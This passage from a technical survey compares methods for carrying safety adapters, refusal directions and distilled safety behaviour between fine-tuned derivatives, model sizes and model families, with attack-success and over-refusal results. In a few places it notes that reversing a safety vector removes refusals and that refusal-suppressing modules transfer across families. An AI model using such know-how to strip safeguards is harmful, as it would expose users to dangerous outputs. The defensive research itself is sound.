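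The three lowest Llama cosines (0.18, 0.40 and 0.41) are probably low because none of those models was built from the chat version. One is the plain pretrained model, from which Meta made the chat version. The other two differ from the chat version by exactly as much as the plain model does, 18.3% of the size of the weight matrix examined, so their makers probably started from the plain model too. The remaining five differ from the chat version by less than 4% and have cosines of 0.86 or more. The cosine between Llama and Qwen was about −0.05, close to what unrelated directions would give.

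Fine-tuning also changed the weights along the base model's safety direction no more than a random update would, so the direction often remains in a fine-tuned model even if that model refuses less.

### SafeGene: repairing a deliberately damaged copy

In *SafeGene*, Wang, Kou and colleagues (2026) build their module by making a safe model unsafe and training an adapter to repair it. They first fine-tune a copy of the safe chat model on 320 harmful examples from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. The original then acts as the teacher and the damaged copy as the student. They use a damaged copy because a model that already refuses harmful requests would leave the adapter little to correct.

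The team attaches a rank-64 LoRA adapter to two of the attention matrices in every layer of the student and freezes everything else. With the weights the team chose, the training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{refuse}} + L_{\text{match}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{benign}}$$

The first term makes safe replies to harmful requests more probable. The second moves the student's next-word probabilities on those requests closer to the teacher's, which carry more information than a single written reply. The third trains on ordinary examples to keep the model useful.

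Next comes the choice of layers. The team runs harmful and harmless prompts through the repaired student and records the average length of the vectors that leave each layer ℓ, written μ below. Each layer gets the score

$$c_\ell = \max\left(0,\; \mu_\ell^{\text{harm}} - \gamma\,\mu_\ell^{\text{benign}}\right)$$

where γ sets how heavily activity on harmless prompts counts against a layer. The team keeps the adapter in the 70% of layers with the highest scores. This is a rough criterion, because it measures the layer's whole output and not the adapter's contribution to it. Vectors also tend to grow longer in later layers, which could favour those layers for reasons unrelated to safety. Even so, layers chosen this way gave a lower ASR than the same number chosen at random.

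The last step adjusts the module to each derivative. The adapter's matrices stay fixed, and training sets only one number per layer, s_ℓ, which multiplies the update there. On Qwen2.5-7B, with 28 layers, that means about 20 numbers. They start at 1, and the team trains them on 64 harmful and 64 ordinary examples with the loss

$$L = L_{\text{refuse}} + 0.5\,L_{\text{benign}} + 0.1\sum_\ell (s_\ell-1)^2 + 0.01\sum_\ell |s_\ell|$$

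The third term keeps each multiplier near its original strength, and the fourth slightly favours switching a layer's update off.

The team fine-tuned five chat models separately on each of four tasks: sorting news by topic, judging film reviews, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering yes-or-no questions. It then added the module to all twenty fine-tuned models and measured attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of harmful requests, BeaverTails, AdvBench and DirectRefusal. The figures below are averages over the four tasks and three request sets.

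| Model | ASR, original (%) | ASR, task-tuned (%) | ASR, with module (%) | Change in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7 | 42.9 | 32.5 | +0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.0 | 51.0 | 29.5 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.6 | 41.9 | 32.6 | −0.32 |
| GLM-4-9B | 23.1 | 23.7 | 11.9 | +1.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 36.7 | 40.2 | 35.8 | −0.68 |
| Average | 32.2 | 39.9 | 28.4 | +0.06 |

Task tuning raised the average ASR by 7.70 points, and the module then lowered it by 11.48, to below its starting level. Most of the overall improvement on the original models came from Qwen2.5-1.5B and GLM-4-9B, while two of the Qwen models ended slightly less safe than their originals. On Llama-3-8B, the module lowered ASR by only 2.79 to 7.74 points, depending on the task. The fact that tuning had done little damage to Llama can't explain this smaller reduction, because tuning had done even less damage to GLM,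 where the module cut ASR in half.

The reuse is also narrower than the name suggests, because each of the five models, including the two sizes of Qwen2.5, needed its own damaged copy and its own module. Each module then served four derivatives.

Outside GLM, models with the module attached still gave harmful answers to about 30% to 36% of requests, according to the main judge, a classifier called Beaver-dam-7B. For Qwen2.5-7B, Wang and colleagues also had a second language model, Qwen3.5-Flash, judge a sample of 2,400 replies. It classified 80 replies (3.3%) from the task-tuned models as harmful without the module and 11 (0.5%) with it. Both judges' results indicate that the module helped, but their estimates of the remaining risk differ by a factor of more than fifty.

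Task accuracy fell slightly, by an average of a quarter of a point across nineteen of the twenty results. The other result, a gain of 5.92 points for GLM on news topics, makes the overall average positive. GLM's accuracy figures look doubtful, because it also scored 99.63% on the yes-or-no questions, where the other models scored between 80% and 89%.

Adding the selected layers with every multiplier left at 1 cut the average ASR of the four Qwen2.5-7B derivatives on BeaverTails from 49.6% to 36.0%. Refitting the multipliers lowered it only slightly more, to 34.6%, so a developer without suitable examples for a new derivative could skip refitting and lose little.

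On the same model, the team compared SafeGene with three other methods for keeping fine-tuned models safe. The average ASR on BeaverTails and DirectRefusal was 33.84% with SafeGene. It was 36.84% with SaLoRA, which changes the fine-tuning procedure itself; 37.75% with SafeMERGE, which merges in a safe adapter layer by layer; and 40.63% with SafeLoRA, which projects the task update onto directions associated with safety. The team ran the other three methods at their default settings.

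None of these tests measures over-refusal, which Wang and colleagues advise checking for. They also tested with single requests from fixed lists, did not search for jailbreaks, and made all the derivatives themselves.

### Safety Direction Adapter: a patch without training

Han and Takahashi tested their own module on models that other people had made and published, which is closer to the situation of a company that downloads a fine-tune without knowing how its maker trained it. Their method involves no training. It takes one safety direction v from the official chat model and uses it to build a rank-one update to a weight matrix W:

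$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

For an input x, vᵀWx is the component of the layer's output along v. The update adds λ times that component, so with λ = 0.2, a component of 5 becomes 6 in the chat model. In a derivative, the stored update adds 20% of the component that the chat model's matrix would have produced for the same input, regardless of what the derivative's own matrix produces. This can restore some of a signal that fine-tuning has weakened.

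To find v, the pair run harmful and harmless prompts through the chat model and take the hidden state at the end of each prompt, before the model replies. They subtract the harmless average from the harmful average and scale the result to length 1. Their main version uses a separate direction for each layer and updates only the two matrices that write each layer's results back into the model's running state. Extraction for a model of this size takes one to two minutes on a single older GPU, and the result is saved as an ordinary LoRA file.

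The tests used fifteen public benchmarks, grouped into four scores from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Safety measures resistance to harmful requests and jailbreak prompts, and Cyber measures refusal to help with cyberattacks. The third score is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answers, and General is accuracy on exam and reasoning questions. The table reports averages across the derivatives of each base.

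| Group | Safety | Cyber | Harmless answered | General | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, official chat model | 55.8 | 61.0 | 27.4 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Eight relatives | 50.9 | 56.1 | 30.0 | 7.3 | 36.1 |
| With patch | 59.3 | 59.1 | 27.9 | 7.3 | 38.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, official chat model | 64.0 | 62.3 | 46.4 | 31.2 | 51.0 |
| Four derivatives | 64.7 | 60.1 | 26.3 | 22.0 | 43.3 |
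| With patch | 68.2 | 69.0 | 24.4 | 22.6 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, official chat model | 64.6 | 74.9 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 52.8 |
| Four derivatives | 66.0 | 66.6 | 31.3 | 23.1 | 46.7 |
| With patch | 67.2 | 70.5 | 26.9 | 24.7 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, official chat model | 55.0 | 66.5 | 44.6 | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| Four derivatives | 52.7 | 66.6 | 41.1 | 43.0 | 50.8 |
| With patch | 58.3 | 69.6 | 33.5 | 40.5 | 50.5 |

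In the Llama-3.2-1B group, average Safety had fallen by 4.9 points, and the patch raised it by 8.5, putting it above the official model's level. Most of the fall came from two of the eight models, the plain pretrained model (down 17.5) and one probably made from it (down 14.2). The other six had lost 1.25 points on average. This is good evidence that the patch adds safety, but weaker evidence that ordinary fine-tuning had removed much.

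The small Qwen derivatives had a different fault. Their Safety score hadn't dropped on average, but they answered only 26.3% of harmless requests, down from 46.4%. The patch made them safer but lowered that share a little further. Because the patch can only push a model towards refusal, a company would want to know which fault a derivative has before applying it.

The larger models, on which the pair doubled λ to 0.4, lost more on other scores for each gain. At 27 billion parameters, Safety rose by 5.6 points and Cyber by 3.1, while the score for answering harmless requests fell by 7.6 and General by 2.5. The mean of the four scores fell slightly. That mean weights over-refusal and safety equally, so an operator with different priorities could reasonably judge the result differently.

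Results for individual models varied more than these averages. Seven of the twenty patched models had a lower mean score afterwards. The model whose safety direction had drifted furthest from the official one, with a cosine of 0.18, gained the most (6.5 points), while some models with cosines near 1 gained nothing or got worse. The cosine was therefore a poor guide to whether the patch would help, and Han and Takahashi advise testing each derivative with and without the patch before release.

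The results depended heavily on how the direction was built. An older recipe takes a single direction from a middle layer and applies it throughout the model at λ = 1. On the small Qwen derivatives, this raised Cyber by 26.8 points, but the models then answered only 4.6% of the harmless requests. The choice of harmless prompts also mattered. On two derivatives where the patch had worsened over-refusal, rebuilding the direction with general instructions in place of the original harmless prompts raised the share of harmless requests answered above the unpatched level, by 1.2 points on one model and 4.5 on the other. However, the second model kept only 1.6 of its 4.6 points of Safety gain. Both derivatives were hand-picked, so these results don't establish that the change would help generally.

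There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Three language models judged the replies by majority vote, and they were unanimous on only 22.4% of them. Rescoring the same replies with a single judge could turn the Safety gain on the small models into a loss. The two researchers therefore treat whether a score rose or fell as more reliable than the size of the change. The official Llama-3.2-1B model scored only 16.9 on General, which combines two tests, one of them the four-option MMLU exam, so that score has little room to fall if the model loses ability. The patch's direction came from fourteen of the fifteen test benchmarks, though from different prompts, so the results don't show how the patch handles unfamiliar kinds of request.

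Han and Takahashi also used fixed prompts and do not claim robustness to adaptive attacks. They leave tests against GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN for later work and exclude attackers who can access the weights. Reversing the vector's sign would weaken refusals, so they plan to release the patches in stages, after a review for misuse.

### What other methods move

Researchers have tried several other ways to transfer safety from one model to related models. These methods differ mainly in what they transfer and where they insert it.

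| Method | What it moves | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGene | Trained low-rank updates | Added to attention weights, with a new multiplier per layer |
| Safety Direction Adapter | A direction and the rank-one updates built from it | Added to the weights that write each layer's output |
| RESTA | The full weight difference between a safe and an unsafe model | Added across the model's weights |
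| SafetyLock | Safety directions in the activations | Added to activations while the model runs |
| EnchTable | A portable safety vector | Merged into the model |
| DAPA | Gate matrices from a safe donor | Put in place of the recipient's own |

RESTA, which Bhardwaj, Do and Poria published in 2024, starts from the same kind of gap as SafeGene. With θ for all of a model's weights, it computes

$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{derivative}} + \gamma\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{unsafe}})$$

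where θ_unsafe belongs to a deliberately misaligned copy of the safe model and γ sets the strength. SafeGene trains a compact adapter to close this gap, whereas RESTA adds the raw difference itself. That saves the training of an adapter but produces a file that can be as large as the model. EnchTable (2026) likewise moves a safety vector, which Han and Takahashi describe as portable between models.

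SafetyLock finds its directions once on the base model, then adds fixed vectors to the activations of each derivative during every reply, without changing the weights. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024), which introduced the method, reports strong defence against fine-tuning damage and prompt attacks, and better overall performance than earlier methods when normal text processing is included.

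The results looked different when Han and Takahashi ran SafetyLock and RESTA on the eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B. The figures are changes from the unpatched models, in points:

| Method | Safety | Cyber | Harmless answered | General | Mean of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | +5.8 | +4.6 | −13.8 | −6.2 | −2.4 |
| RESTA | +5.9 | +2.2 | +1.6 | −0.5 | +2.3 |
| Safety Direction Adapter | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |

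SafetyLock improved safety about as much as RESTA, but it almost halved the share of harmless requests that the models answered. Of SafetyLock, RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter, only RESTA reduced over-refusal. RESTA and the Safety Direction Adapter tied overall, so the choice between them depends on whether the operator cares more about harmful answers or needless refusals.

The comparison probably favours the pair's own method, because its direction came from prompts in the test benchmarks, while the two rivals used data released by their developers. The pair also ran each rival at one fixed strength. SafetyLock's heavy over-refusal may mean that this strength was too high for such small models, and testing several strengths would show whether it was.

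### DAPA and the question of a shared base

DAPA copies parts of a safe model into a less safe one. In *Decoupled Alignment for Robust Plug-and-Play Adaptation*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2024) first swapped individual matrices from a safe model into an unsafe one and measured how much the final hidden state changed. The gate matrices in the MLP blocks had the largest effect, especially in the middle layers. (These gates are part of the model itself, unlike a risk gate that switches a module on.) They then searched for a small set of layers to transplant by repeatedly dividing the candidates and testing the parts on a few harmful questions. In Llama-2-7B, this search selected five gate matrices, which contain 3.25% of the parameters.

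Unlike an added module, a transplant overwrites whatever fine-tuning changed in the matrices it replaces, including changes the task needs. An operator can undo it only if they saved the recipient's old matrices.

In the main experiment, donors and recipients belong to the same model family and have the same size. Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, is the donor for both Llama-2-7B and a Chinese-language model built on Llama 2. DAPA is therefore a method for closely related models, although the relation is looser than when a safety patch is applied to a model fine-tuned from the chat model. Five of the seventeen recipients are plain pretrained models that never had the donor's safety training, so DAPA adds safety to them rather than restoring it. The relation is less certain for the Mistral pairs, because the paper links to version 0.2 of Mistral's chat model as the donor and version 0.1 of the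 plain model as a recipient, without establishing that both came from the same pretrained weights.

Only part of the donor's safety transferred, even between closely related models. Luo and colleagues measured the share of 128 AdvBench requests that got a refusal or another safe reply. The donor, Llama-2-7B-chat, scored 99.2%, while Llama-2-7B rose from 37.2% to only 42.2%. Luo and colleagues report an average gain of 14.42 points across all seventeen recipients, although the individual results in the same table average 13.7. One Mistral derivative's share of safe replies fell from 19.4% to 15.6%.

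Gemma-2B had the largest gain, from 22.1% to 73.4%, but it also lost the most ability. Its MMLU score fell from 33.6 to 24.8, about the level of guessing, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, tripled. A model that has lost much of its ability may give fewer harmful answers because it gives fewer useful ones. The five Llama-2 recipients improved by an average of 11.8 points on AdvBench, but only 4.2 on HarmBench and 3.1 on JailbreakBench.

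## Moving a module to a different base model or size

SafeGene, RESTA and the other methods for derivatives work among close relatives. A company that replaces a 3-billion-parameter model with an 8-billion one, or moves from Llama to Qwen, gets matrices with new shapes and new internal directions. Papers often report that a safety method "transfers" to such a model, and the word can mean three different things:

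- The training recipe works on another model. The developer repeats the procedure there and gets a new module. SafeGene transfers between its five chat models in this sense, since each needed its own module.
- The same weights work unchanged. The developer copies the module's file to another model and attaches it.
- The weights work after translation. A conversion step fits the old module to the new model's shapes and directions, without repeating the safety training.

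A training recipe that works on many models is useful, but the developer still has to train a new module for each one. Copying or translating an existing module's weights would avoid that training, and would let other teams use the module on models its builders never saw.

### Shapes and directions

Llama-3.2-3B represents each token as a vector of 3,072 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B uses 4,096. This number is the model's width. For a matrix that turns one such vector into another, a LoRA file made for the 3B model contains

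$$B:\;3072\times r,\qquad A:\;r\times 3072,\qquad \text{so}\quad BA:\;3072\times 3072$$

The corresponding matrix in the 8B model is 4096 × 4096, so a 3072 × 3072 matrix can't be added to it. Keeping the adapter separate doesn't help, because A takes 3,072 numbers as input and would receive 4,096. Neither does changing the rank r, because the size of BA doesn't depend on it. The two models also have 28 and 32 layers respectively, so their layers don't pair up one to one.

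Padding B and A with zeros would make the file load. But the module would then apply weights learned on the smaller model to the first 3,072 numbers of each vector, and there is no reason to expect those numbers to represent the same things in the larger model.

The same problem remains when the widths are equal. Suppose someone takes a model and rotates its whole internal space with a matrix Q, so that every hidden state h becomes Qh. If they also change each weight matrix from W to QWQᵀ, the rotations cancel and the model gives exactly the same replies as before. (In current models this takes a small rearrangement of the normalisation steps.) The old adapter no longer fits, though. For it to work as before, its matrices have to become

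$$B' = QB, \qquad A' = AQ^{\top}$$

In a two-dimensional example, harmful requests point along (1, 0) and the adapter measures that direction. Rotating the vectors by a quarter turn moves harmful requests to (0, 1), so the adapter measures zero for them. It now responds to whatever points along (1, 0), which might be a feature of cookery questions.

Two separately trained models differ by more than a rotation, so no Q makes them match exactly. Han and Takahashi found that the safety directions of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B were almost unrelated, even though the two models have the same width.

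### Copying weights unchanged

Copying a module unchanged is most likely to work when the two models share an origin. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) trained LoRA modules on the plain pretrained versions of Qwen, Gemma and Llama models and attached them, without further training, to the instruction-tuned versions. For comparison, it also trained modules directly on the instruction-tuned versions. The differences were small and inconsistent. Both kinds of module defended about equally well against fixed attack prompts and against attacks that use many queries. The directly trained modules did better against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, especially on Qwen, but the copied modules often reduced capability less. Some of the directly trained Qwen modules made the model refuse ordinary programming tasks that it would often attempt with a copied module.

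Each recipient in that test was a later version of the model on which the module was trained, with the same size and shapes. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, ran a harder test between two sizes of Qwen2.5. Their method, rank-one safety injection (ROSI), calculates its module without training. It finds a safety direction from 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, much as the Safety Direction Adapter does. This direction, the safety vector ŝ, goes into every matrix that writes to the model's running state:

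$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat{s}\,\bar{w}^{\top}$$

Here w̄ is the average of the rows of W, and α sets the strength. For an input x, the product w̄ᵀx is the average of the entries of the output Wx, so the update adds ŝ in proportion to that average. The Safety Direction Adapter instead amplifies the part of the output that already lies along its safety direction. The ROSI formula does not tie the size of the added term to how harmful the request is, or guarantee that the term points in the right direction, so the case for the method rests on experiments.

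With a new vector calculated for each model, ROSI raised refusals of harmful requests on all nine chat models tested, by between 0.2 and 18.2 points. It was less reliable on the four Dolphin models, which their makers fine-tuned to ignore safety. It lowered the refusal rate on three of them, including a 3B Qwen version that fell from 50.0% to 33.6%. These models gave little refusal signal to extract. Putting a safety instruction in front of the prompts during extraction improved the results on all four, and the Qwen version reached 86.0%. The method therefore depends on the new model having some internal representation of refusal, or on a prompt that can produce one.

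Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B have the same width, so Abu Shairah and colleagues could swap their vectors. These are the attack success rates (ASRs), in percent, on fixed sets of harmful and jailbreak prompts:

| Model and vector | DAN | HarmBench | WildGuardTest, all | WildGuardTest, adversarial | WildGuardTest, plain | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, none | 32.3 | 7.2 | 12.1 | 24.0 | 2.4 | 81.2 |
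| Its own vector | 5.0 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 11.0 | 0.2 | 43.9 |
| Vector from 32B | 5.0 | 0.9 | 4.3 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, none | 42.0 | 18.4 | 14.8 | 28.2 | 3.9 | 83.3 |
| Its own vector | 21.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 | 19.9 | 2.7 | 72.6 |
| Vector from 14B | 28.7 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 2.9 | 76.9 |

The borrowed vector improved safety in both directions. On the 14B model, it did at least as well as the model's own vector on every test and 9.4 points better on WildJailbreak. On the 32B model, it did somewhat worse than the model's own vector on every test, achieving 60% of that vector's gain on WildJailbreak and 95% on HarmBench. Scores on six capability tests barely changed, except for a 2.1-point loss on one test for the 14B model, which the model's own vector also caused.

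This is surprising given the rotation argument, and the study doesn't establish why it happens. The team suggests that the larger model may have learned a clearer representation of safety. The two models also come from the same developer and probably saw similar training data, which may have given them partly matching directions. The published comparison doesn't include the cosine similarity between the two vectors, or a test with a random vector of the same length to show how much the direction matters. It also doesn't report how often the models refused harmless requests with the borrowed vectors, so some of the 14B model's extra safety could be a general increase in refusals.

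Only ŝ moved between the models. The average w̄ came from the recipient's own matrices, and the layers didn't have to be matched because the method uses one vector for all of them. A LoRA module trained for the 14B model would have been harder to copy, because the 32B model has more layers and larger MLP blocks. The swap also saved very little work, since a developer who has the recipient can calculate a new vector. On Qwen2.5-3B, a vector calculated from a single pair of prompts raised refusals from 89.8% to 99.1%. The transfer is therefore more useful as evidence about how models represent safety than as a way to save work.

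### Translating the weights

A translation has to estimate something like Q from the two models. *Cross-LoRA* (2025) uses only their weights. It applies the singular value decomposition to both models' weight matrices, keeps the strongest directions, finds the linear map that best aligns the two sets, and projects the LoRA update through it. The method needs no prompts or training, and the paper claims strong transfer between Qwen, LLaMA and Gemma. Its weakness in principle is that having similar strengths in the weights is weak evidence that two directions represent the same thing.

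Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, estimate the map from the models' behaviour on the same text. Their modules use representation fine-tuning. For a hidden state h, a module trained on the donor model adds

$$\Delta(h) = W_2^{\top}(W_1 h + b)$$

W₁ and W₂ each have eight rows, so the module takes eight measurements of h and makes a change in eight directions. It acts on every other layer of the donor, and only at the last token of the prompt. To paste it into a recipient, the team follows these steps:

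1. Run the same 1,030 prompts through both models and record the hidden state of the last token at every layer. The prompts are ordinary ones, such as a request for help with a book-club invitation. The team calls these records activation profiles.
2. Match layers by relative depth. Layer 14 of 28 in the donor goes with layer 16 of 32 in the recipient.
3. For each matched pair, put the recipient's recorded states in the rows of a matrix X and the donor's in the rows of Y. Least squares then gives the best linear map in each direction, with X⁺ and Y⁺ for the pseudoinverses:

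$$C_{R\to D} = X^{+}Y, \qquad C_{D\to R} = Y^{+}X$$

4. When the recipient reads a new prompt, convert its hidden state to the donor's space, apply the module there, and convert the change back. With hidden states written as rows,

$$h' = h + \Delta\left(h\,C_{R\to D}\right)C_{D\to R}$$

Between Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, the two converters for a layer pair have shapes 4096 × 3072 and 3072 × 4096. Together they contain 25.2 million numbers, or 352.8 million for the 14 pairs, far more than the module itself. Since every step is linear, an operator could multiply the converters into W₁ and W₂ once and discard them. The result would be an ordinary eight-direction module of width 4,096, with about 65,500 numbers per layer.

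A converter built from 1,030 recorded prompts can carry at most 1,030 independent directions, and it discards any part of a new hidden state that lies outside them. The prompts are unrelated to jailbreaks, so it wasn't obvious that the converter would preserve the directions needed for refusal.

To test this, the team trained refusal modules on both Llama models with a mix of 10,000 harmful and harmless WildJailbreak prompts, then translated each module to the other model. The ASR below is for 2,000 disguised harmful prompts, with Llama Guard 3 judging the replies. People checked the replies to 221 harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks.

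| Model and module | ASR (%) | Harmless prompts refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 36.85 | 1.36 |
| Trained on the 8B model | 28.55 | 2.26 |
| Translated from the 3B model | 20.40 | 4.52 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, none | 31.30 | 3.17 |
| Trained on the 3B model | 12.20 | 8.60 |
| Translated from the 8B model | 16.40 | 14.48 |

On the 8B model, the translated module was safer than the one trained there directly, partly because direct training went badly. An earlier checkpoint from the same run had reached an ASR of 21.05%, but further training made it worse. The translated module beat that checkpoint by 0.65 points, or 13 prompts. The donor's module was also strong, cutting the 3B model's ASR by more than half.

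In the reverse direction, the 8B module lowered ASR by 8.3 points on the model it was trained for, but by 14.9 points after translation to the 3B model. A faithful copy shouldn't have a larger effect than the original. The smaller model may be easier to push towards refusal, as the results of direct training suggest. Or the translation may add a general push towards refusal that has little to do with harm, which would fit the rise in refused harmless prompts from 7 to 32 out of 221. Broken output could also lower ASR, because a safety judge is unlikely to mark nonsense as harmful. The refusal experiment includes no capability test, but when the team translated modules for step-by-step reasoning, some recipient models didn't follow the requested format, changed language or produced nothing useful.

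The two models are also more closely related than their sizes suggest. Meta has said that it made the 3B model by pruning the 8B one and training the result further, so some of the 8B model's internal directions may have survived. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues acknowledge that refusal modules work less well between dissimilar architectures. Modules that suppress refusal transferred more easily between model families. One trained on Qwen2.5-7B raised the share of AdvBench requests answered harmfully to an average of 41.2% on the other models, though no module had much effect on Gemma-2-2B. A technique for sharing safety modules therefore also lets people share modules that remove safety, and on this evidence it may work better for those.

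Moving a module takes very little compute. Computing all the converters for a pair of models took 6.35 seconds on average on a laptop processor. Profiling needs only one pass over each prompt, and the profiles can be reused for any later module. If someone publishes the donor's profiles, the recipient's owner doesn't need to run the donor. Someone still has to train the original module, so the total compute saved grows with the number of recipients.

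### Distilling the behaviour into the new model

A developer can also train the new model to imitate a safe one instead of moving the module. The base is then no longer frozen. Training produces a complete new set of weights, so there is no small file to update, switch off or restore.

Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, chose this route because their source of safety is a whole model rather than a module. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, is a small model whose developers built safety into its pretraining. The developers rewrote moderately unsafe web pages with safer wording and context, and turned the worst ones into refusals and educational articles. Safety learned this way survives later fine-tuning unusually well, but SafeLM scores only 26.56 on MMLU, barely above guessing, so Shang, Zhang and colleagues aimed to pass on its safety without its weak general performance.

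The student writes its own replies to prompts from the teacher's safety data. At each position l, the teacher supplies its probabilities q for the next token, and training moves the student's probabilities p towards them:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_l \sum_v p_l(v)\log\frac{p_l(v)}{q_l(v)}\right]$$

The loss is large when the student assigns a high probability to a token v and the teacher assigns it a low one. If the student gives a harmful continuation a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds about 2 to the loss. A second loss, on ordinary instructions and safety examples, protects the student's general ability. It is weighted 0.3, and the distillation loss is weighted 0.7.

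Moving a module to another model family raises a problem similar to the mismatch in width, because the two models split text into different tokens and so assign probabilities to different tokens. SafeLM treats "ammonium" as one token, for example, while Llama splits it into "ammon" and "ium". The team used an existing method, GOLD, which groups tokens that cover the same stretch of text and compares the groups. A simpler method that pairs tokens by position made the 3B student less robust than ordinary safety training did.

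The robustness test was one pass of fine-tuning on GSM8K, which contains nothing harmful. Attack success rate (ASR) is averaged over four sets of plainly worded harmful requests, and utility over four capability tests.

| Model and safety training | ASR before fine-tuning (%) | ASR after (%) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B, the teacher's own line | 0.16 | 0.80 | 27.42 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, ordinary safety training | 2.58 | 14.16 | 48.00 |
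| SmolLM2-1.7B, distilled | 0.16 | 5.16 | 48.20 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary safety training | 0.55 | 18.74 | 51.29 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, distilled | 1.70 | 11.57 | 51.10 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary safety training | 0.47 | 16.66 | 52.08 |
| Llama-3-8B, distilled | 0.44 | 11.86 | 54.51 |

The distilled students lost less safety than students with ordinary safety training, and kept their general ability. SmolLM2, which has the same architecture and tokens as the teacher, benefited most. Both parts of the method were necessary. When SmolLM2 learned from the teacher's replies instead of its own, its ASR after fine-tuning was 15.47%. When the teacher had only ordinary safety training, its ASR was 15.82%.

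Nearly all of the distilled student's advantage on Llama-3-8B comes from one set of requests, TDC, where its ASR after fine-tuning was 10%, against 28% for the other student. Judging by the percentages, TDC probably has 50 requests, so the difference is about nine replies. Across the other three sets, the distilled student averaged 12.5% and the other 12.9%, and the distilled student did slightly worse on JailbreakBench. The 3B student has a larger advantage on those three sets, at 11.4% against 15.7%.

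Shang and colleagues then replaced some of the mathematics examples with harmful ones, using the SmolLM2 student and a different test set and judge. With no harmful examples, ASR after fine-tuning was 21.4% for the distilled student and 38.4% for ordinary safety training. With 10% harmful examples, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and from 20% upwards the two were about equal. The teacher's own ASR was still only 23.2% at 20%, so much of its resistance didn't transfer to the student, even within one architecture.

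The same approach worked on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a model that reads images. Fine-tuning on science questions raised the attack success rate (ASR) of a version with ordinary safety training from 0% to 33.26%, while the ASR of a version that also learned from the text-only teacher rose to 8.82%.

### Whether robustness to attacks moves too

Modules with adversarial training have faced the most deliberate attacks, but their cross-model results all concern reusing the training method, not the trained weights. He and colleagues tested their low-rank correction on Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, training a new module for each. They placed the module at layer 12 in Pythia, layer 18 in Qwen and layer 8 in Llama, and limited the disturbances in training to 0.2 on Pythia and 0.5 on the other two. Pythia-1.4B and Qwen2.5-3B have the same width, so a module trained on one would have loaded into the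 other, but the team reports no such swap.

Even the recipe's ranking against other methods changed with the model. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded 15% of the time against the module on Llama and 58% against R2D2, the method that trains on real attack text. On Pythia, it succeeded 33% of the time against the module and 19% against R2D2. A robustness figure from one model is therefore a poor predictor of robustness on another. These results don't settle which method is better, because R2D2's result depends on how many rounds of training the team could run. The models were text classifiers, and He and colleagues leave open whether the gains carry over to models that write replies.

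The other attack-trained modules were also trained separately for each model. Xhonneux and colleagues trained CAT and CAPO on each chat model, and Li, Si and colleagues trained circuit breakers on each reasoning model.

The experiments that did move something used weaker attacks, or a closer relative as recipient:

| Study | What reached the new model | Recipient | Tests on the recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
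| He and colleagues | Nothing; a new module each time | Other families and sizes | GCG through the module, random tokens |
| *Constitutional adapters* | LoRA weights, unchanged | Instruction-tuned version of the same model | Fixed, many-query and multi-turn attacks |
| Abu Shairah and colleagues | A safety vector, unchanged | Another size in the same family | Fixed harmful and jailbreak prompts |
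| Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues | A translated module | Another size in the same family | Fixed jailbreak prompts |
| Shang and colleagues | Behaviour, by retraining the new model | Same size, and larger models from another family | Plain harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning |

No one appears to have moved a module trained against attacks to a different base model or size, run an adaptive attack on the recipient model, and published the results. It is therefore unknown whether such a module would stay robust after the move.

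There are reasons to expect a module to lose robustness when it is moved. Command-V fits its converters to hidden states from ordinary prompts, so the translated module should behave like the original on similar inputs. An attacker searches for inputs that aren't similar, and the fitting doesn't constrain how the module behaves on them. The ROSI paper says that its method isn't a standalone defence against jailbreaks. Even a perfect translation would carry over only part of the defence, because adversarial training fits a module to the weak points of one model, and an attack on the recipient would look for the recipient's own.

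With modest compute, a team could directly test whether a translated module keeps its robustness. They could train a module against attacks on Llama-3.2-3B, translate it to the 8B model, and run GCG with its gradients passing through the translated module. Comparing it with a module trained against attacks on the 8B model itself would show how much robustness the translation had lost. Until someone does this, a developer who needs resistance to attacks on a new base model has to repeat the adversarial training there and test the result.

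## What later fine-tuning and other adapters do to the module

A safety module can stop working even on the base model it was trained for. If a customer adds a task adapter for medical or legal questions, the module's file stays the same but the model around it changes, which may unintentionally weaken refusals.

### How a task update cancels a safety update

When both adapters are active, a layer computes

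$$y = (W + \Delta W_{\text{safety}} + \Delta W_{\text{task}})(x + \Delta x)$$

Here x is the input the layer would receive without the task adapter, and Δx is the change the task adapter makes to x through earlier layers. ΔW_task can cancel what ΔW_safety adds to the output, and Δx can hide the signal that ΔW_safety measures.

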